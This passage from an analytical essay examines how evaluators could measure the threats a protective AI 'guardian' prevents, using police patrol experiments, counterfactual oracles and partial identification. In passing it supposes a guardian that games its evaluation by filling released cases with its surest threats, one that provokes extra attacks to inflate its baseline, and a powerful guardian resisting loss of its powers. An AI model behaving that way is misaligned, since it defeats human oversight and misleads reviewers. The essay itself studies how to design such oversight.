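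The released cases also can't include threats that the guardian fails to flag. Investigators could look for those in a random sample of unflagged cases, which leaves nobody less protected. Insurers face a similar problem because they usually investigate the most suspicious claims, which can teach them the wrong signs of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) suggests choosing each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, so that some unlikely ones get checked too.

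The weighting also requires independent cases. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advises releasing or blocking the whole session. A guardian's operators would likewise have to release a whole plot. If they released one of the plotters' ten DNA orders while the guardian seized the other nine, they would learn little about what the plotters could have done.

To measure deterrence and provocation, operators would have to withdraw the guardian from whole regions or for whole periods, and let attackers find out.

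### Police patrols in Kansas City

The best-known experiment in withdrawing protection from whole areas took place in Kansas City, Missouri. Kelling, Pate and colleagues (1974), in *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, studied 15 police beats with about 148,000 residents. They matched the beats in groups of three by crime, calls for service, income and other characteristics. In each group, one beat kept its usual single patrol car, another got two to three times as much patrolling, and the third got no routine patrols. Officers entered the third beat only when someone called for help, and spent the rest of their time on its edges or in neighbouring beats assigned extra patrols.

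The experiment ran from October 1972 to September 1973. Kelling and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of beat in burglary, car theft, robbery or vandalism. Residents were about equally afraid of crime in all three, and the police arrived about equally fast.

One explanation is that routine patrols deter hardly anyone. Another is that visible policing didn't change much. *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?* (Sherman and Weisburd, 1992) reports Richard Larson's objection that cars answering calls gave the beats without patrols almost as much police presence as usual. Nobody had measured that presence independently. Three of the experiment's evaluators disputed his criticisms in *A response to "What happened to patrol operations in Kansas City?"* (Pate, Kelling and Brown, 1975). A later recalculation with Larson's own formula also found that police presence differed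 greatly between the beats with extra patrols and those with none.

Sherman and Weisburd add that 15 beats were too few. Outdoor robberies rose by 300% in the beats without patrols, but this was less than one extra robbery a month and not statistically significant. In *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?* (2023), Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues reanalysed the original crime records. They compared the beats with extra patrols to those with the usual level, and combined crimes into broad categories to get larger numbers. Their results suggest that patrols modestly reduce crime, though they call the findings "not unequivocal".

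Kansas City still had police protection throughout the experiment. Officers came when residents called, and helicopter and dog units worked as usual. Kelling and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about withdrawing police entirely. A guardian's evaluators could make that mistake if they stopped its routine surveillance in a region, left it ready to respond to emergencies, and treated the resulting threat count as the number that would arise without it.

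Random selection also doesn't stop attackers from moving between regions, as thieves apparently did in Blattman and colleagues' experiment in Bogotá. It doesn't reveal the effect common to all regions either. To measure that effect, the guardian's operators would have to withdraw the guardian everywhere for a while.

### Cities that lost their police

In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. An improvised, unarmed watch corps replaced the police but could do little unless it caught criminals in the act. According to Sherman and Weisburd, robberies in Copenhagen rose tenfold, as did property crimes reported to insurers.

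Robberies had already been increasing, from about ten a year in 1939 to ten a month in 1943, so the arrests may not account for the whole rise to more than 100 a month. But a jump that large and sudden is hard to attribute to the earlier trend. Fraud and embezzlement don't seem to have increased much. The culprit is usually obvious once somebody discovers one of these crimes, so losing the police made less difference to the risk of getting caught.

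Police strikes have had similar effects. During a 1969 strike in Montreal, burglaries rose 13-fold and bank robberies 50-fold. A 1976 strike in Finland, which Sherman and Weisburd consider perhaps the best studied, brought significant increases in shop robberies, theft and injuries from assault.

These cases are much stronger evidence than Kansas City that some kinds of protection deter crime. But they involved the removal of ordinary protection, whereas a guardian's evaluators would want to know how many threats arise when the guardian is gone and the police are still there.

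### Short gaps and announced gaps

A strike is also a poor guide to the long-run crime rate because everyone knows about it. Somebody planning to rob a bank next month has a good reason to do it during the strike instead. The 50-fold rise in Montreal therefore probably includes some robberies that would have happened later anyway, and robbers could hardly have kept up that rate for a year.

If criminals don't notice a gap in protection, the comparison can instead make the protection look less effective than it is. In an experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd compared 55 high-crime places where police patrolled more with 55 similar places where they patrolled as usual. The extra patrols cut calls about crime by 13%, although some of that crime may have moved elsewhere. When the police cut back the extra patrols in summer, the effect lasted about six more weeks. An evaluator who looked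 only at the first month after the cut would have concluded that the extra patrols had made no difference.

A gap also needs to last longer than an attack takes to prepare. If engineering a pathogen takes a year, a surprise one-month gap would show only what happens to plots begun while the guardian was running. It would miss anyone who would have started a plot without the guardian. Some responses could take even longer, if people who had never considered an attack started to consider one after watching others succeed.

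Operators might try to solve the timing problem by pausing the guardian at random and telling the public only that pauses happen. These pauses would measure how many attacks the guardian stops, but not how many people it deters, because if it were off 2% of the time and nobody could tell when, attackers would have almost as much reason to fear it as before. Measuring deterrence requires the most dangerous kind of withdrawal, one that is long and public, so that attackers know the guardian is gone and believe it won't be back soon.

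### An oracle that learns from unread answers

Random withholding can also improve forecasts. In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Its answers can still change the world, so rewarding it for accuracy may give it an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive.

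The oracle writes its answer, and a random process then decides whether anybody will see it. Usually people do, and the oracle gets no reward. On rare occasions, which they call erasures, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and automatically scores the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true outcome and o is the answer. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for stating the expected outcome, such as −(F − o)². The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the average outcome in that situation, E(F | E).

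Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. An oracle designed to make its public forecasts come true would have forecast 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the profits companies made when nobody read its forecasts, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its forecasts remained wrong when people read them, as intended.

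For threats, this would correct for a forecast's effect on its own outcome. In the earlier example, where a public forecast leads defenders to take precautions, the counterfactual oracle would answer 120, the number of threats that arise if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing that answer would make it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes such self-negating prophecies as exactly what we want when we ask an oracle about future risks.

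However, the 120 threats would arise in a world where the guardian is still running, because erasure removes the forecast's influence but not the guardian's. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tries the treatment when an erasure happens. By the same logic, an oracle could learn to predict how many threats would arise without the guardian only if erasures also switched the guardian off.

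Suppose there are 100 regions, and each has a 1% chance every month of an erasure that also withdraws the guardian. About 12 of the 1,200 region-months in a year would then go unprotected. The oracle would learn from those 12 to estimate the threat rate without protection in the other 1,188, using local conditions such as wars or cheap laboratory equipment. This would make better use of each withdrawal than a simple average, but 12 examples a year are few to learn from. One-month withdrawals in single regions would still not capture slow plots or worldwide fear.

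*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning. Nobody would have to lose protection, but as with any simulation, the forecast would depend on the model being right.

Using several oracles can spoil the design. If two countries each ask their own oracle about next year's threats, erasing one answer leaves the other public. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the first oracle would then predict a world where people have read the second oracle's answer. A comment on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raises the same worry about groups that build oracles separately, and suggests they would have to coordinate their random draws.

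That post also emphasises that the learning system must not be able to predict the selection. Likewise, a guardian should not be able to predict which cases its operators will release. If it knew which 50 they would release, it could fill those places with its most certain threats and make its false alarms look rare.

### Three years without a catastrophe

All these tests depend on something happening while protection is off. Suppose a region goes without the guardian for three years and no catastrophe occurs. If catastrophes arise independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of three years without one is e^(−3λ). This is 5% when λ is about 1, so at 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about one catastrophe a year.

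After *T* years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3/*T*, so showing that catastrophes happen less than once a century would take 300 such years. Withdrawing protection from 100 regions for three years would provide 300 region-years, but even if no catastrophe occurred, the upper limit would be one per century in each region, or one a year across all 100.

A few years without a catastrophe are also likely even when the danger is considerable. If a catastrophe would happen once in ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years is 74%. Seeing one in three years wouldn't narrow the estimate much either, because it is compatible with average rates from about one in 120 years to nearly two a year.

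Measuring the guardian's effect is harder still. Suppose it reduces the rate of catastrophes in a region from one every ten years to one every twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, evaluators would need about 470 region-years with the guardian and the same number without it. About 47 catastrophes would occur in the unprotected group before evaluators could be reasonably confident that protection works.

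Counting attempts would help because they are more common than catastrophes. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a region with one catastrophe a year has about 20 attempts a year, or 60 over three years. Three years of counting would therefore give an estimated rate of 20 attempts a year, give or take five. But somebody has to detect the failed attempts, and converting attempts into expected catastrophes requires a success rate, which is hard to estimate when successes are so rare.

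### Exposing people to danger in order to learn

Some police officers in Kansas City felt the experiment would tamper with people's lives and property. The department and the evaluators therefore checked crime figures every week and agreed to suspend the experiment if crime rose noticeably in a beat without patrols, which never happened. Such a rule can limit the damage from burglary, but it would be almost useless against an engineered pandemic, because the first week of harm could already be catastrophic.

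*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses a milder form of withholding in medicine, where models predict patients' risks for their doctors. Patients in a hold-out set can receive the same treatments as everyone else, but their doctors don't see the risk score. Researchers can then retrain the model on data from these patients, whose care the score hasn't influenced.

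Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how many patients to hold out. Holding out more patients makes the updated model more accurate but denies a useful score to more people who could benefit from it. They prove that this approach can keep total costs growing only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. A population 1,000 times as large would then have about 100 times the total cost, or one-tenth the cost per person.

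The harm from testing a guardian might not shrink in this way. When a doctor lacks a risk score, usually only the patient is in danger, but a pathogen from an unprotected region could reach everybody. Even if that region's government had agreed to the test, its neighbours might not have.

Refusing to test a protective AI can also lead to harm, because an AI that does more harm than good would stay in use. Suppose the AI prevents ten serious harms a month if it works, so pausing it for three months would allow 30. If it instead causes one more harm a month than it prevents, shutting it down would avoid 120 harms over ten years. The pause would be worthwhile if the chance that the AI does net harm were above 20%, because at 20% the expected harms avoided and allowed are equal (0.2 × 120 = 0.8 × 30).

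This calculation assumes that three months are enough to find out and that the harms are similar in size. These assumptions are reasonable for frequent harms that people can recover from, such as ordinary network intrusions, but not for pandemics, where one of the 30 harms could kill millions and three months without a pandemic would provide almost no evidence. The ethical and scientific cases for withholding protection are therefore both weakest for the threats that matter most.

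### Safer ways to withhold protection

Withholding protection is least objectionable before the guardian covers everyone. If its operators can add only five regions a year, some regions have to wait anyway, and the operators could choose the order by lottery. A lottery makes the order unrelated to how threats in each region would have changed without protection, as difference-in-differences requires. But as with any staggered rollout, the comparison ends when the last region joins, and it misses any effect the guardian has on all regions alike, including those still waiting.

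After that, operators could delay the guardian's actions instead of cancelling them. In 50 randomly chosen cases, it might keep watching until the last moment when it could safely step in. Perhaps 25 suspects would turn out to be harmless, 15 would abandon their plans and ten would go ahead until the guardian stopped them. This would show how many early interventions would have been unnecessary. It wouldn't show whether human defenders would have stopped the ten who went ahead, or how many people the guardian had deterred from starting. The operators would also need to know when the last safe moment was, and they might not find out until they had waited too long.

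Another option is to hand cases to human defenders, as in the example with 50 released cases. This shows how well people handle threats already pointed out to them, but without the guardian they would have to find the threats first. If they would notice four of the ten real threats on their own but can stop nine when given a list, the test makes ordinary protection look more than twice as good as it is. Withholding the list would make the test more realistic but also more dangerous.

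Operators could also withdraw protection only against minor threats, such as attempts to deface websites, and keep it against threats involving pathogens or power grids. There would be enough cases for a precise estimate, and mistakes would do little harm. But the estimate might not apply to major threats, because different attackers respond to different things. For example, counting only frauds in Copenhagen in 1944 would have suggested that the police deterred almost nobody.

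## Bounds on the baseline and the burden of proof

Operators can't safely withdraw a guardian's protection against the worst threats, and the guardian's records fit many baselines equally well. Evaluators can still report the full range of baselines that the data and their assumptions allow, an approach economists call partial identification. More observations of the same kind won't shrink this range below a certain width, but a stronger assumption or a new kind of evidence can.

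### Assumptions with some slack

Dozens of studies have not produced a consensus on how American right-to-carry laws, which let people carry guns in public, affect crime. An ordinary comparison assumes that two states, or two years in one state, would have had the same crime rate under the same law. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) used data from Virginia, Maryland and Illinois and assumed only that the rates would have differed by no more than a stated amount.

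Suppose a region covered by the guardian had 100 threats last year and has 70 this year, while an uncovered neighbour rose from 95 to 110. An analyst could assume any of the following about the covered region's baseline.

| Without the guardian, the region would have had | Exact baseline | Slack | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same count as last year | 100 | ±20 | 80 to 120 |
| The same count as its neighbour | 110 | ±15 | 95 to 125 |
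| The same change as its neighbour | 115 | ±10 | 105 to 125 |

The three assumptions contradict one another unless they are given some slack. They are then all compatible with any baseline from 105 to 120, so the guardian prevents between 35 and 50 threats. If the ranges hadn't overlapped, at least one assumption would have been wrong.

The last two rows apply only if there is a neighbour that the guardian doesn't affect. If attackers there also fear the guardian, only the first row is usable, and the guardian prevents anywhere from 10 to 50 threats.

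### Taking the slack from the past

The result depends heavily on how much slack the analyst allows. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, base that slack on the years before a policy began. In one version of their method, the changes in covered and uncovered regions may differ after the policy begins by up to M times the largest difference in any earlier period. Setting M to 1 assumes that no later difference exceeds the largest earlier one.

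The guide to HonestDiD, the software for this method, uses the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, American public health insurance for people on low incomes, as an example. With M at 1, the expansion raised the insured share of low-income childless adults by 1.7 to 7.2 percentage points. With M at 2, the range is −0.1 to 8.8, which includes zero. The breakdown value, the M at which the conclusion stops holding, is therefore about 2.

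In the earlier difference-in-differences example, the guardian appeared to prevent 40 threats. Suppose the two groups' yearly changes had never differed by more than 12 in the decade before launch. With M at 1, the guardian prevents between 28 and 52 threats in its first year, and the breakdown value is 40/12, or about 3.3. A critic who doubts that the guardian reduces threats would need to believe that something else pushed the groups apart more than three times as far that year as in any year of the previous decade. But the yearly gaps could add up to 36 by the third year, and the same estimate of 40 would then have a range of 4 to 76.

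Choosing the slack from the data is risky. In *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity*, Kwon and Sun (2026) set a similar limit on how much a policy's effect varies between groups. They warn that choosing this limit from the data generally gives intervals that are either invalid or far too wide. They recommend trying a series of values and using knowledge of the subject to judge which are plausible.

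### When the past is already affected

Rambachan and Roth's method relies on a period that the policy hadn't yet touched. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, shows what goes wrong otherwise. If people start reacting in the last period before launch, the observed gap between the two groups' changes in that period is

Δ = δ + φ,

where δ is the gap that would have existed anyway and φ is the effect of people reacting early. The data show only the sum.

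Suppose attackers in the regions due for coverage learn of it a year ahead, which deters 12 threats that year. Without the news, threats there would have risen by 12 more than elsewhere. The two effects cancel, so Δ is zero. If that is the only earlier change on record, the slack is zero for any M, and the method's estimate is that the guardian prevented exactly 40 threats. If threats in the covered regions would have kept rising by 12 a year more than elsewhere, the guardian has cut the yearly count by 64. The estimate leaves out the 12 threats deterred early and another 12 from the faster growth after launch.

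Fenaroli's remedy is to set limits on the early reactions as well. The true effect equals the estimate, plus φ, minus the gap in trends after launch. If early reactions could have removed or added up to 12 threats and M is 1, the guardian prevents between 16 and 64. More generally, when Δ is zero and early reactions changed the count by at most A, the guardian certainly reduces threats as long as

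A × (1 + M) < 40.

If M is 1, A can be anything below 20, and if M is 3, A must be below 10. Without limits on either M or A, the data are compatible with an effect of any size.

One of Fenaroli's applications is Medicare Part D, a prescription drug programme for older Americans that the government announced two years before it began. Some people may have put off buying drugs until their coverage started. Once Fenaroli allowed for this, a smaller gap in trends was enough to overturn the conclusion that the programme raised drug spending. The conclusion still held for gaps up to the size of the largest one before launch.

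Fenaroli assumes that nobody was reacting in the first period on record and that the uncovered group stays unaffected throughout. Both assumptions are doubtful when a guardian that has run elsewhere for five years reaches a new region. However large M is, we also can't infer the size of the common effect from the worst past gap.

### The break-even trend in the ten regions

In the example of ten regions with no common comparison, average threats fell from 100 a month to 92 after the guardian started work. The baseline is 100 plus the outside trend, so an analyst needs limits on that trend.

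Suppose the monthly average never fell by more than 5 or rose by more than 15 from one year to the next in the decade before launch. If the outside trend stayed within those limits in the guardian's first year, the baseline was between 95 and 115, and the guardian prevented between 3 and 23 threats a month in each region. This assumption excludes two of the three explanations that fit the counts, because those two require trends of +30 and −15.

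Chance widens the range a little. Even if a long record establishes the starting level of 100, an average of 92 from one month of counts in ten regions could easily be off by 6, so the range would be −3 to 29. A full year of counts would narrow the range to about 1 to 25.

The guardian has no net effect on threats if the outside trend is −8, which gives a baseline of 92. If threats would have fallen by more than 8 without the guardian, it is increasing them. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) calls such a value a tipping point and suggests asking people who know the subject whether an error that large is likely. Here, a fall of 8 is only slightly larger than the largest yearly fall on record. Reviewers should therefore look for anything that might have cut threats unusually fast in the launch year, such as the end of a war or a repair to widely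 used software.

Investigators can also test the break-even point by examining attackers' motives. The outside trend and the common effect add up to +10, so if the trend were at the break-even value of −8, the guardian's common effect would add 18 threats a month in every region. At least 18 of the 92 observed threats, or about one in five, would then be reactions to the guardian. Investigators could check this in a random sample of 200 cases. If 20 were reactions to the guardian, the share among all threats would probably be between 7% and 15%, which is too low for the guardian to be increasing threats overall. This assumes that the sample is representative, the attackers' motives are clear, and the local estimate of 30 threats per unit of coverage is right.

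Other decisions have other break-even points. If reviewers consider the guardian's surveillance acceptable only when it prevents at least ten threats a month in each region, the baseline must be at least 102, which requires an outside trend of +2 or more. A trend of +2 is well inside the range. The 200 cases wouldn't settle whether the guardian meets the target, because a common effect of just over 8 threats would fall short of it.

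Estimating the guardian's effect in a new region requires a wider margin of error than estimating it where the guardian already operates. Rubinstein and colleagues make this point about states that haven't adopted a policy. Past errors in predicting a state's outcomes without the policy are a poor guide to errors in predicting its outcomes with the policy.

### Threats the guardian may not touch

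A comparison outcome can narrow the range. It is a kind of threat that the guardian is not allowed to act on but that responds to the same outside conditions as the threats it does act on. Epidemiologists call this a negative control.

For example, the guardian's mandate might cover attacks on power grids and hospitals but exclude ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Both kinds of attack become easier when hacking tools get cheaper. Suppose ransomware attempts rise 12% in the year after launch, from 1,000 a month to 1,120. The same growth would take the guarded threats from 100 to 112. If the two growth rates never differed by more than 5 percentage points before launch, the outside trend is probably between +7 and +17 threats.

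The table combines this with the other evidence.

| Evidence | Outside trend | Baseline | Threats prevented per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past yearly changes | −5 to +15 | 95 to 115 | 3 to 23 |
| Past changes and the motives in 200 cases | −4 to +15 | 96 to 115 | 4 to 23 |
| Past changes and ransomware | +7 to +15 | 107 to 115 | 15 to 23 |

Studying motives barely narrows the range, but it does provide good evidence against a net increase in threats. If the guardian doesn't affect ransomware, we can use the ransomware figures to determine whether it prevents at least ten threats per region.

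The guardian may itself affect the number of ransomware attempts. Attackers who find power grids too well defended may turn to small businesses. If 40 of the 120 extra ransomware attempts came from such attackers, growth excluding them was 8%, and the guardian prevents between 11 and 21 threats per region instead of 15 to 23. The guardian could also reduce ransomware, for example by shutting down a market for stolen passwords, and the baseline would then be too low.

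Evaluators can test whether the guardian affects ransomware by comparing regions with high and low coverage. If it has no effect, ransomware should have grown equally fast in both. Growth of 18% in one group and 6% in the other would suggest that it does have an effect. However, this test would miss an effect of the same size everywhere, as difference-in-differences does. A publicly known outage is a better test, since guarded threats should change during it and ransomware shouldn't. A second comparison outcome, such as credit card fraud, also helps. If fraud and ransomware grew at similar rates before the launch and at different rates after it, the guardian may be affecting at least one of them.

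A comparison outcome that closely resembles the guarded threats is more likely to share their trend, but attackers can also switch between the two more easily. Engineered pandemics may have no suitable comparison, because any similar crime would be almost as rare.

### What a range that includes zero should allow

Without new evidence, the range of possible baselines widens each year. If the outside trend can be anywhere from −5 to +15 in each of two years, the baseline in the second year lies between 90 and 130. With 92 threats still observed, the guardian's effect could be anywhere from adding 2 threats a month in each region to preventing 38. Reviewers then have to decide how much authority to give a guardian that may be doing no good. Nobody has had to argue this about a real guardian, but two opposing positions are easy to foresee.

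One side would tie the guardian's authority to the lower end of the baseline range, because the guardian can inflate the rest. This rule would discourage secrecy. If the guardian withheld data and the range widened from 95–115 to 85–135, the upper end would rise by 20 and the midpoint by 5, but the lower end would fall by 10, so the guardian would lose authority. However, the guardian could still raise the lower end by provoking more ransomware, which would shift the estimated trend upwards. The rule works only if the evidence comes from sources that the guardian can't influence.

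This side also holds that anyone with power over other people should have to show that this power does some good. I find this argument persuasive for the period before the guardian launches.

It is weaker after ten years. By then, human defenders may have lost their skills, and reviewers would need a range based on what would happen after a shutdown.

A further premise is that too much authority is harder to correct than too little, since a powerful guardian might resist losing its powers. This matters a great deal for a system like Yudkowsky's Sysop and much less for a narrow one that people can switch off. The premise's weakness is that too little authority can also allow irreversible harm, such as a pandemic.

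Opponents of the lower-end rule reply that it could remove needed protection against catastrophes because proof is lacking. They are right that the proof may never come. Catastrophes are so rare that the estimated range for engineered pandemics would almost certainly include zero for centuries, whether the protective AI was excellent or useless. Applying the rule to pandemics would therefore amount to deciding not to have a protective AI.

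People on this side also point to the stakes. If the guardian reduces the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by between 0 and 1 percentage point, it saves between 0 and 100,000 lives a year on average. A reviewer who gives the top figure a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise assumes no benefit, would expect it to save 10,000 lives a year.

But the same reasoning applies to disasters the guardian might cause. If it could raise the yearly chance of an equally deadly war by up to 0.2 points, keeping it could lead to an average of 20,000 deaths a year, while removing it could lead to 100,000. A reviewer who wants to avoid the worse mistake would keep it. If both figures were 1 point, this reasoning would favour neither choice. The answer therefore depends on upper limits for disasters nobody has seen, and a company selling the guardian could choose limits that suit it. Old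 records provide a modest check, because if no such pandemic occurred in the 60 years before launch, the rate in those years was probably below about 5% a year.

The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that the protection would simply disappear. Police and health agencies would remain, and reviewers can remove some of the guardian's powers while keeping others. Modest evidence might justify screening DNA orders, which places little burden on honest customers, but reading everybody's private messages should require much more evidence.

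A middle course is to let the guardian's authority expire unless the range for the baseline narrows. For example, reviewers could grant authority for five years and renew it only if the range is at most 10 threats wide and lies above the observed count. The ransomware example, with a range of 107 to 115, would meet that condition. An expiry rule would give operators a reason to collect evidence they might otherwise prefer not to see.

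The easiest way to narrow a range is to assume less slack, so the reviewers would have to fix M and the comparison outcomes at the start and accept a narrower range only if it is based on new data. A known expiry date would also give attackers a reason to wait. Ending the AI's powers one at a time, with human defenders already trained to take over, would make waiting less attractive.

For rare catastrophes, five years of effort might not narrow the range, and expiry would then have the same effect as the lower-end rule, five years later. A fairer condition would use evidence that the operators can collect in five years, such as how many planted imitation threats the guardian detects, how well human defenders handle cases without it, and how many attackers are reacting to it. If the operators fail to collect that evidence, the authority should lapse. If they collect it and the range still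 includes zero, the reviewers could renew the least intrusive powers and let the others expire.
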